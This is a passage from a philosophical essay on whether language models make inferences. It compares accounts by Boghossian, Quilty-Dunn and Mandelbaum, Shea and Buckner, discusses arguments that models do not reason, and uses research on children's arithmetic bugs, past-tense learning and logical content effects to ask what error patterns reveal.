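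The strongest complaint about bare inferential transitions is that the category excludes too much. People can surely infer that an apple is coloured from the fact that it is red, and this inference depends on what "red" and "coloured" mean, not on the form of the thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the transition is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought "If something is red, it is coloured", and is otherwise an association. They admit that this may look like a stipulation, and challenge critics to find another way to separate inferences from associations. They say less about generalising from experience, where they rely on others to show how a mind could compute probabilities over sentence-like thoughts.

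Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree with Boghossian partly about which subject to study. Hlobil, who writes about conscious inference by persons, explicitly sets aside bare inferential transitions as a separate topic. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also leave room for a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is disposed to endorse the transition by thinking "this, therefore that". A logician who rejected modus ponens in theory might keep making bare transitions that conform to it, but would not endorse them.

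### Computation that does not depend on its content

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) contrasts two styles of computation. In a content-specific computation, the system goes directly from a particular range of inputs to a particular range of outputs. In a non-content-specific computation, it processes all its inputs by a common principle that does not depend on what they are about.

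A basic network that labels pictures computes in the content-specific way. It learns to label one set of pictures "train" and another "cherry", but how it treats trains is little guide to how it should treat a new kind of picture. This is also why training such a network on something new can make it lose what it learned before. The network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every picture, but Shea is concerned with the patterns of activity that represent things, not the arithmetic that produces them.

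Content-specific computation gives a quick answer after a great deal of training. A general procedure can use something the system has encountered only once, but may need more computation each time. Shea argues that human conceptual thought combines both.

This distinction defines inference only if we add a further premise. On a strict reading, only steps that are not specific to their content are inferences. The valid weather argument then counts as an inference if the system would take the same step with any other subject in place of rain. The invalid one also counts if the system affirms the consequent whatever the subject, because a principle that applies across subjects can still be a bad one. But a network trained on weather reports might learn two separate mappings specific to those contents, one from rain to wet streets and one from wet streets to rain. Neither would be an inference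 on the strict reading, although the first matches a valid argument.

Non-content-specific computation need not be logical. Shea discusses systems that record each situation they have met and the reward that followed. In a new situation, such a system averages the rewards from similar ones, giving more weight to the closest matches. Shea argues that using stored memories in this way requires non-content-specific computation, even though the procedure compares situations rather than applying a rule like modus ponens.

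The strict reading would exclude much ordinary thought. When an experienced cook smells the pan and concludes that the onions are burning, for example, that would not count as inference if the cook relies on a learned mapping. A looser reading that counts both styles as inference would include too much, because a network would make an inference every time it labelled a picture. Shea's distinction therefore seems more useful for describing how a system gets from one representation to another than for deciding whether to call the step an inference. Researchers have to examine a language model's internal computations to find out which style it uses.

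### Flexible categorisation

*Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) defines categorisation as treating different things as the same, and lists inference as one of its functions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner goes further and gives the least demanding account of inference. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, his 2019 account treats judgements that sort things into categories by their similarity as the simplest form of inference. He regards inference as a refined form of association and does not accept a sharp boundary between the two.

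Buckner's main example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them, so they can safely attack it. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand judges from its likeness to earlier cases that it is safe to attack. The same animal would look dangerous to her on firm ground. Her judgement depends on how she interprets the giraffe in that setting. He thinks this interpretation fulfils enough of the role of taking, without requiring a belief about support.

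Buckner wants an account of inference that can include animals and infants who cannot yet speak. Boghossian's condition seems too intellectual for them, and bare inferential transitions require sentence-like thoughts that they may not have. Buckner focuses mainly on practical inference, which ends in a choice of action, but he expects a similar account to work for beliefs.

On Buckner's account, the two weather arguments are much more alike than they are in logic. Someone may recognise a rainy night as the kind that leaves the streets wet, or wet streets as the kind of scene that follows rain. Both judgements rely on similarity to past experience, and either may be reliable, depending on how often the cleaning lorry comes. The account sets only a minimum for inference, so he can agree that some people also reason by formal rules. But similarity alone does not explain why modus ponens remains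 valid when the thinker has no relevant experience.

The minimum may be too low. If only conditioning can change the lioness's response, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she has merely learned an association. Buckner can reply that her response to giraffes isn't fixed, since the same sight has a different significance in a different place. Whether she is making an inference then depends largely on how flexible a response must be. Flexibility seems to come in degrees, whereas the other accounts try to draw a line between what is inference and what isn't.

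### The triage program on each account

On Boghossian's account, the hospital's triage program does not infer anything, because nothing in it takes the symptoms to support a conclusion. But the program learned from the decisions of hospital staff, and a doctor who dismissed a woman's nausea may have made a faulty inference. Many such inferences may have produced the pattern in the records, so the program's errors could result from the staff's bad reasoning.

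For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the answer depends on how the program works. If it multiplies each symptom by a weight, adds up the results and admits the patient when the total is high enough, its states have no sentence-like structure and it applies no logical rule. Another version could store statements such as "If a patient has nausea and no chest pain, send the patient home", together with a general procedure for applying any statement of that form. This version would much more plausibly make bare inferential transitions, provided that its stored statements count as representations.

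Shea's distinction also separates programs that might behave identically. The version with weights has learned a content-specific mapping from symptoms to decisions, while a version that kept all the old records and looked up the most similar patients would use a procedure that works the same way for any kind of record.

Buckner's account is the most favourable to the program, which sorts patients by their likeness to earlier ones. But a program that always gave fatigue the same weight would have little of the lioness's flexibility. It would be closer to that flexibility if it treated fatigue as a warning sign when the patient also had jaw pain, and as harmless after a night shift.

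Engineers could in principle make all these versions send home exactly the same patients. The accounts would still differ on which versions were inferring, so we couldn't settle that question from the number or pattern of errors.

### Faulty inferences and wrong outputs

An argument from error to reasoning may still seem attractive, because a bad inference is an inference. Gottlieb and colleagues defend this principle in reply to an argument that language models do not think because any inferences they made would be incorrect. They note that "incorrect inference" does not work like "kosher bacon". Something described as kosher bacon is not bacon, but a teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

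The principle that a mistaken inference is still an inference holds on very different accounts. On Boghossian's account, a person who wrongly takes some premises to support a conclusion has still taken them to support it. On the account that uses bare inferential transitions, a bad formal rule is still a formal rule. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that the sand in Buckner's riverbed is slightly too thin to trap a giraffe, and that the lioness cannot see the difference. She attacks and gets kicked in the head, but she has still judged by similarity that the giraffe was safe to hunt. Shea's distinction gives the same result, since a system can apply either a general principle or a learned mapping and still get the wrong answer.

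If a blow to the head causes a system to draw a strange conclusion, that misinference does not meet the third condition for a bare inferential transition, because something intervened. But a system can only fail to carry out a rule it already has, so the mistake still implies that the system can infer.

An error of reasoning shows that a system reasons, or at least can, but it is hard to establish that an error is one of reasoning. Someone who argues that a chatbot must reason because it reasons badly has assumed the conclusion.

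We directly observe only a wrong output, which can arise without faulty inference. A person who hears a false report of rain may use a valid inference, modus ponens, to reach the false conclusion that the streets are wet. A doctor may work out the right dose and write down the wrong number. A faulty thermometer gives wrong readings without inferring anything. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, a person whose associations lead them to an illogical thought has not made a faulty inference either, even if it looks like one from outside.

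Bad reasoning can also produce a correct output. Valaris imagines that Tom believes certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and a sign of imminent death. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are actually a symptom of advanced disease, so the conclusion is true and the evidence does support it, but Tom's reasons for thinking so are irrational. Millière and Buckner give a similar warning about tests of language models. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or fail because of a difficulty unrelated to the ability the test was meant to measure. Counting a model's wrong answers therefore does not measure how many faulty inferences it made.

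Even if Buckner's account is right and the triage program infers, it isn't clear that it infers badly when it sends home a woman with a heart attack. Her symptoms resemble those of earlier women whom the staff sent home. Gottlieb and colleagues call the lioness's inference bad even though she could not have seen that the sand was too thin, and by that standard the program's inference is bad too. If a good inference only has to fit the evidence the reasoner has, the lioness and the program may both have inferred well and reached the wrong result.

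## Arguments that language models do not reason, and replies

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, deny that ChatGPT makes even bad inferences, because they deny that it thinks. Gottlieb and colleagues restate their argument for language models in general:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

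The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. Here a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang intend the first premise to hold by and large, so it allows for the mistakes people regularly make about probability. To support it, they imagine a supposed thinker whose conclusions never fit its evidence. They think it would be better to deny that this individual is a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one.

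This example suggests only that a thinker must get some inferences right, but the first premise is that a thinker must get most of them right. Stoljar and Zhang could weaken that premise to match, though they would then need a stronger second premise, that a model would never infer correctly.

Stoljar and Zhang's reason for the second premise may be strong enough for that. Gottlieb and colleagues report it as the claim that a model's evidence is always about statistical patterns among tokens and never about the world. Suppose that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is" in the training text. A model that concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France would confuse a word with the thing it names, like someone who thinks the city has five letters because "Paris" does. Stoljar and Zhang accept that the model's inferences might be correct if its conclusions are about tokens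 too. This weakens the second premise, because a system that reasons well about tokens is rational by the definition above. The argument would then show at most that models do not think about the world.

Another problem is that evidence about words can probably be evidence about the world. Historians learn about ancient Rome largely from texts, which are evidence about Rome because many of the writers knew the place. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a historian also has beliefs about the writers and their reliability, while a model has only the patterns in the text. Goldstein and Levinstein give a different answer in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict the next word, so training may select for internal states that track cities as well as their names. If it does, the model's premises could be about Paris itself.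 We can't tell whether this has happened just from knowing that the training data were text.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor's probability estimates are bound to be incoherent, so someone could exploit them with bets. For example, a person who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, loses 20p whatever the weather. But a gambler with incoherent odds can still think, so falling short of ideal rationality doesn't show that models cannot. Nor does Goldstein's argument help Stoljar and Zhang, who need models to make far more frequent errors.

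### To infer badly is still to infer

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue in three steps, each about the same stretch of time:

1. If a system is being irrational, it is making incorrect inferences.
2. If it is making incorrect inferences, it is making inferences.
3. If it is making inferences, it is thinking.

So an irrational system thinks. Stoljar and Zhang themselves accept the first and third steps, and the second is true on very different accounts of inference. The second is also similar to what we say about perception, where someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.

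However, a system that is not rational may be either irrational, which on this argument implies that it thinks, or arational, which means that standards of rationality do not apply to it. A rock is arational because it does not think, but Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that there could also be arational thinkers.

The reply works well against anyone who says that models infer badly and therefore do not think. It less clearly refutes Stoljar and Zhang, who could accept all three steps and still deny that a model's transitions are inferences at all. An illegal chess move is still a move in some sense, but we may doubt that someone who never follows the rules is playing chess. Stoljar and Zhang's example is of a system that always seems to infer incorrectly, and the three steps do not settle whether such a system is inferring, which depends on what inference is. If inference requires only a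 formal rule built into the mind, a mind with only bad rules could still infer. Such a mind could not infer if we can attribute inferences to a system only by making reasonable sense of most of what it does.

### Purely associative minds

Gottlieb and colleagues expect any thinking that language models do to be associative, so they do not think the models are irrational. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" may think of lawyers without judging that lawyers are unscrupulous. This is a kind of thinking, but the step is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Their claim goes beyond the fact that neural networks consist of weighted connections, since a network built from such connections could in principle carry out a different kind of process.

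Their test assumes that evidence can change an inference but not an association, which changes only through conditioning. Someone who vomits after eating a dish may feel sick at its smell for years, even after learning that poison, not the dish, was the cause. One form of conditioning is extinction, as when a bell that used to signal food keeps ringing but no food comes. Another is counterconditioning, in which the association acquires an opposite value, as when a dog learns from a shock collar not to leave the yard. If only these methods, and not reasons, directly change a transition, it is probably associative.

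They apply the test to four ways of changing a model's behaviour:

- **Further pretraining.** A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Training on Wikipedia, where the pair is rare, weakens the link. They classify this as extinction.
- **Fine-tuning on human preferences.** If people give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. They classify this as counterconditioning.
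- **Changing the temperature**, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. They compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain. It alters behaviour but does not act on any particular transition, so it shows nothing about what kind of transition it was.
- **Chatting.** A user can give the model information or an argument, and the answer often changes.

The hospital's triage program fits the associative description well. It accepts only a list of symptoms, so nobody can persuade it to take women's symptoms seriously, and its engineers would have to retrain it. A chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Monday, and the chatbot says yes because the museum opens every weekday. The user points out that Monday is a public holiday and that the museum closes on public holidays, and the chatbot now says no. It would have kept its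 answer if the user had instead mentioned that Monday would be rainy, so it seems to be responding to a reason.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model can't revise its answer for a new reason given in a chat message. They argue that a consideration can be the model's own reason only if the model believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. Because the weights don't change during a conversation, they conclude that a message can't produce a new belief.

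This argument seems to overlook judgements that last only as long as a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds, although they will remember none of it an hour later. A model could keep such a judgement in the text of the conversation, which affects the computation of every later token. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the text a model writes while reasoning as an important part of the process leading to its answer, but denies that this text faithfully explains the computation. So the museum answer could depend on the message about the holiday without any change in the weights, but a sentence such as "You're right, it's a holiday" would not show that it did.

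The test also has trouble with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the prompt. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning, especially if the model uses a rule. But the test identifies a transition as associative only if conditioning is the only way to change it directly. If chatting changes transitions in some third way, the test doesn't settle whether they are associative.

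Revision alone doesn't show reasoning either, because a model that gives way to every objection is responding to the fact that someone objected. We would need to compare its responses to good and bad counterarguments that are equally forceful in tone. There is some evidence that older models were bad at telling them apart. In a 2024 study by Payandeh and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt told them to be critical. That counts against those models as judges of arguments, but people also accept fallacies, and even a weak ability to tell good reasons from bad ones is more than we should expect from association alone.

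### Explanations from a statistical process

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models produce text that looks like the result of abduction but do not perform it. Abduction is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, such as from a wet lawn to rain in the night. A fuller version, inference to the best explanation, compares several possible causes and accepts the one that best explains the evidence.

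Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a car won't start on a cold morning. The chatbot may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then conclude that the battery is more likely, as a mechanic might. According to those who argue that language models do not reason, the chatbot produces this answer because people have written many explanations of car trouble, often ending with the most likely cause. Its answers systematically resemble reasoning because the training text contains the products of human reasoning. But the model does not check its explanation against the car, and it tends to offer one even when a careful person would ask for more information.

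Floridi and colleagues are right that a good explanation is weak evidence of how a model arrived at it, especially when the explanation is a common one. It doesn't follow that a statistical process cannot reason abductively. They say that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates the probabilities of causes from their effects, can effectively infer the best explanation of a patient's symptoms. The relevant difference is that the network assigns probabilities to diseases, while a language model assigns them to tokens. They make this contrast when they say that people who see smoke infer a real fire, but models predict the word "fire". This is close to Stoljar and Zhang's reason for their second premise, and the same reply applies. A model that outputs probabilities for tokens may represent fires while calculating those probabilities.

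Floridi and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests because the models may have seen many similar problems. They predict that the models will fail when a problem has an unfamiliar twist. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but we have to test that prediction each time we use the hypothesis to explain a success. If we attribute every success to familiar material and every failure to a lack of reasoning, no result could count against the view.

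### The model as a Markov kernel

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Højer finds that definitions of reasoning usually involve thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that this is a poor description of what language models do. A model is better described as a Markov kernel, a function κ from each context to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The context includes at most a fixed number of recent tokens, and the process is "memoryless" in the sense that nothing before them affects the next token. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the context can include a long conversation and the model's own intermediate steps.

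Højer proposes two measures of how closely such a function conforms to logic. The first asks how much the probabilities change when we alter the context in a way that should make no logical difference. The second asks how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by some rule:

κ(conclusion | premises) ≥ 1 − δ

The smaller the δ for which this holds in every case the rule covers, the better the model conforms to the rule. In an invented example, a model reads the premises "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "It rained." It gives "wet" a probability of 0.97 as the next word of the conclusion. With the premises in the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.80, so δ must be at least 0.20 to cover both cases.

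Training rewards agreement with the training text and does not directly reward a model for keeping these numbers small, so any logical consistency reflects regularities in that text and is not guaranteed. Højer therefore recommends replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample or making a prediction. Philosophers use the word differently, since for them an inference is already a step of reasoning. Floridi and colleagues would also say that a model performs purely statistical inference, but they treat the comparison with abduction as an analogy.

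Højer's measures could make disputes about consistency more precise. The lack of a guarantee is a weaker reason to deny reasoning, since people have no guarantee of consistency either. Describing a model as a kernel also doesn't specify the process that produces the probabilities. A pocket calculator that adds eight-digit numbers also maps a finite set of inputs to outputs. We could write that function as a very long list of sums and answers, but the calculator works out each answer by a procedure.

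### Block's lookup machine

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

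Block's machine is a poor description of language models because no model could store its list. Even if only ten tokens were sensible at each point, a conversation of 100 tokens could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a rumour that GPT-4 had 1.7 trillion (1.7 × 10¹²) weights. A model has to use the same weights for vast numbers of contexts, so it must exploit what those contexts have in common. Training it on one example can change its answers to many others, for better or worse, whereas correcting one conversation in Block's list would leave the rest unchanged.

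Models memorise some passages of their training text, and the comparison with a lookup table is fairer for those passages. A system that isn't a lookup table may still not reason, since it could rely on shallow similarities between contexts. Block's example shows why describing a model as a Markov kernel can't establish whether it reasons. His machine and a careful reasoner could in principle give the same probabilities for every context, and would then be the same kernel.

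### Why debunking explanations fall short

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common ways of arguing that language models lack minds or mental capacities, one of which points to the models' failures. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers, and a model that fails when a task changes slightly may have done something similar. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think people often apply it too quickly. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters, which is a problem with its input more than with its reasoning. Critics also need to say how different a question must be from the training examples before a correct answer counts as more than recall.

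The other strategy appeals to how developers train a model or how the model works. Its proponents argue that if next-token prediction explains an answer, we don't need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues say this succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is better.

The first condition often fails, just as a description of someone's neurons does not rule out their having intentions. Training a model to predict the next token may even include training it on reasoning tasks. To predict how "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" continues, a system has to complete an argument, whether by logic or in some other way.

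On the second condition, a debunking explanation is simpler because it mentions no mental states, but it may be less informative. In a false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also pass different tests of that ability. The explanation that it predicts the next token is equally consistent with passing and failing them. The claim that the model matches superficial patterns is more informative, since it predicts failure when the details change. But that is a separate hypothesis about what the model learned, and next-token training doesn't imply it.

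Training may explain some outputs that appear to show experience or reasoning. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences. The same caution seems right for phrases such as "let me check that", which a model could copy from texts where people reason. Solving an unfamiliar problem is better evidence of reasoning, because copying such phrases would not be enough to solve it.

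They defend modest inflationism, the view that people's ordinary descriptions of chatbots provide some evidence, which other evidence can defeat, that chatbots have mental states. They apply this view mainly to beliefs and desires that require only an internal state with the right content and effects. They count rational deliberation, like consciousness, as a more demanding capacity. So their paper weakens the case against reasoning in language models but gives only limited support to the claim that models reason.

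Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Grzankowski and colleagues note that Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness aside. They start with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a recipe, and take them literally. They then argue that something that answers questions normally understands them and knows things, and that something that knows things has beliefs. Critics often object that models lack something necessary for thought, such as a body or contact with the things their words refer to. Cappelen and Dever reply in each case that models have it or that thought doesn't require it. They also argue that fabrications and failures of reasoning do not disqualify models, because people make comparable mistakes.

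Cappelen and Dever are right that the objectors need to defend their requirements. But their argument relies heavily on its first step. People would also say that Block's machine answered their questions, and most would probably take this back, or stop meaning it literally, once they learned about the list. Cappelen and Dever could say that the everyday observation is strong evidence, but that discovering a list would outweigh it. Discoveries about how a language model works internally could then outweigh it too.

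## What patterns of error reveal about the process behind them

Psychologists can use a child's wrong answers to learn a good deal about how the child subtracts, which they cannot observe directly. Two children with the same score may make different mistakes, one because they misunderstand borrowing and the other because their attention lapses. Researchers now study language models in a similar way.

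### Faulty procedures for arithmetic

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that he made arithmetic mistakes at random. He added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave a 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave a 1, and 2 + 1 gave a 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The boy followed his faulty procedure almost without error, and he made the same mistake in multiplication.

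Brown and colleagues call a faulty version of a procedure a bug. A common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child with this bug would work out 15,300 − 9,522 as follows:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top number | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom number | | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Child's answer | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

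The correct answer is 5,778. The bug also predicts when the child will be right. A child with this bug still correctly answers 31 for 58 − 27, because no column requires borrowing.

One wrong answer is rarely enough to identify a bug. Suppose a child says that 52 − 27 is 35. The child may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or may have borrowed ten for the units column and forgotten to reduce the 5. Both procedures give 35. To tell them apart, a teacher could set 53 − 27, for which the first procedure gives 34 and the second gives 36.

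Brown and colleagues built a computer game, BUGGY, in which teachers had to find a simulated pupil's bug by choosing sums for it. One team saw that the pupil made 17 + 5 equal 13, tried two similar sums, and decided that it was adding the carried digit to the units digit, so that 12 became 3. The game then tested this theory on 21 + 39, where it wrongly predicted 51. A pupil who ignored the columns and added up all the digits would also get 13 for the first sum, but would get 15 for this one. The team's sums were too much like the first example to distinguish the two rules.

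In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) say that a child has a bug only if an investigator can predict, over a whole test, which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which people do something they did not intend. To explain where bugs come from, they propose that a child who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure reaches an impasse and improvises a repair. The same gap in knowledge can therefore lead to different errors. In 305 − 8, for example, a child may not know how to borrow from the zero in the tens column. One child might add ten to the 5 and change nothing else, which gives 307. Another might also reduce the 3 to 2, which gives 207.

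*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half the children analysed. Even a successful diagnosis doesn't prove that the child followed the diagnosed procedure. Brown and VanLehn count errors as systematic if some procedure produces them, but someone could write a procedure for any consistent set of answers, if only by listing them. In a later chapter, they call their catalogue of bugs ad hoc by design, because they described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. The better evidence that children follow these procedures is that nearly all of them were small variations on the correct one. Each procedure also predicted many answers, while a list of answers would predict nothing about a new problem.

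### The past-tense debate

Young children often say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again. The traditional explanation is that they first memorise words, then learn a rule for adding "-ed" and apply it too widely. "Goed" seems good evidence of a rule because adults don't say it, so the child can't have copied it from them.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this in 1986 with a small neural network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network contained no stated rule, and training strengthened or weakened connections between sound features of the two forms. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. It then began making errors like "goed" on irregular verbs it had previously got right, but recovered with further training. So many verbs add "-ed" that the connections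 favouring it temporarily outweighed the others.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the resemblance to children was largely an artefact of the training. The errors appeared because the proportion of regular verbs had suddenly jumped, and Pinker and Prince found no such jump in what children hear or say. The network also made errors that weren't childlike, such as giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They also argued that sounds alone don't determine the past tense. A baseball batter "flied out" because this verb comes from the noun "fly", although it sounds the same as the verb whose past tense is "flew". In their view, people memorise irregular forms and use a rule for the rest, so a child says "goed" when they can't recall "went" in time.

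Pinker and Prince were right that a similar curve of errors isn't enough to show a similar process. But Rumelhart and McClelland had shown that a system with no stated rule can make errors that look like a rule applied too widely. Deciding between the explanations requires verbs for which they predict different results. A rule for adding "-ed" should work on any verb, however strange it sounds, while a system that relies on similarity to known verbs should do worse on strange ones. In a 1993 study by Sandeep Prasada and Pinker, people readily added "-ed" to unusual invented verbs, but the network often failed, turning "frilg" into "freezled", for example.

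This counted against that network more than against neural networks in general. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell argued that a more modern network learned the past tense so well that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms did not apply to it. One can still ask whether such a network has learned a rule or a very good set of similarities, and people now ask the same about language models.

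### Errors of content and errors of form in logic

A formal rule applies to any subject, so mistakes that depend on the subject are evidence that the reasoner is not using such a rule alone. People make many such mistakes. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but people accept it more readily than an argument of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect.

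The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose wrongly. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. They then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

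Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models in 2024, similar to those in people. The models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one than when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on problems that people took longer to answer. If content effects show that a system can't reason, then people can't reason either. But people and models may show these effects for different reasons. A person may have a general ability to reason that familiar knowledge sometimes helps and sometimes disrupts, while a model may have only the familiar knowledge.

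Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found errors that seem to depend on the form of the inference. They asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises in inferences involving "if", "must" and "might". For each pattern they used 20 ordinary examples and 20 with nonsense words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled." Guessing would give 50% on the patterns whose validity nobody disputes. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% when it had to answer immediately, and many models improved when they could write out their reasoning first.

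Nearly all the models accepted some plain fallacies. If your keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, it doesn't follow that they might be in both places at once, but even the best models tended to say that it did. Many models also contradicted themselves. Given the premise "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been at the wedding", they said that one could infer Mary's absence from "It's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding", but not from "Sue might not have been at the wedding", even though they agreed that "not must" and "might not" are equivalent.

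Holliday and colleagues suggest that these models had overgeneralised a valid pattern, modus tollens, which goes from "If p then q" and "not q" to "not p". The sentence with "It's not the case" looks like that pattern, while the one with "might not" doesn't. The error resembles "goed", which also extends a rule that works in simple cases to a case where it fails. Across all the patterns they tested, the models' answers to the ordinary and nonsense versions were strongly correlated, at 0.85. Memories of particular weddings or keys can't explain this correlation. The models seem to have responded to the form of the sentences, though perhaps more to their surface form than to their logical form.

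These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that the best language models match or surpass people on complex reasoning problems, including some logical ones, but still fail some very simple puzzles.

### Everyday causal problems

Formal logic is unfamiliar to most people, so it may be a poor guide to how they usually think. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) instead compared people and models on everyday situations. One problem reads: "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali." The choices are "North of" and "South of", and the correct answer is "North of" because turning around doesn't move the painting. The study used 433 problems in 11 categories. The missing words described the outcome in some and the cause in others.

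Each of 142 people answered 55 problems, and 46 models answered the whole set. The people were right 71% of the time. They got 92% right when an action changed something's state as expected, but only 79% when a small alteration to the story meant that nothing should change. They were also slightly better at compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%). Someone who used the rule that turning round doesn't move things should find both equally easy.

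The models had similar strengths and weaknesses. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan measured how strongly it favoured the right option over the wrong one, and found a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of category and question type. The match on individual problems was looser, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model predicted a person's answers about as well as other people's average answers did.

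Inattention could also have produced low scores, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people and later repeated the problems they had got wrong. Scores on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and the odds of an error the second time were 3.84 times as high after an error the first time. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the errors, although a correlation of 0.60 leaves room for some lapses. The paper's numbers are inconsistent, as its methods section gives 49 people for the retest and 25 models.

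Another set of problems changed only a detail that should not matter. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the problem replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. Studdiford and Lupyan take this to show that people match the whole situation to familiar patterns, such as stew heating on a stove. But writers don't usually mention a stove for no reason, so readers may also have supposed that Ali was heating the stew and that the story had left out a step. That would be a sensible inference about what the writer meant, but it counts as an error because the test scores answers by the literal wording. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked people only for the more likely answer.

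They then looked for the parts of the models responsible for the resemblance. They call these parts neurons, but the parts are attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. To test a head, they recorded its activity on an altered problem and inserted that activity while the model processed the original one. Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters the content but not the answer, while changing "North" to "South" alters the structure and the answer. They counted a head as content-sensitive if inserting the "mountain" activity affected the model's output more than inserting the "South" activity did, and as structure-sensitive if the reverse was true.

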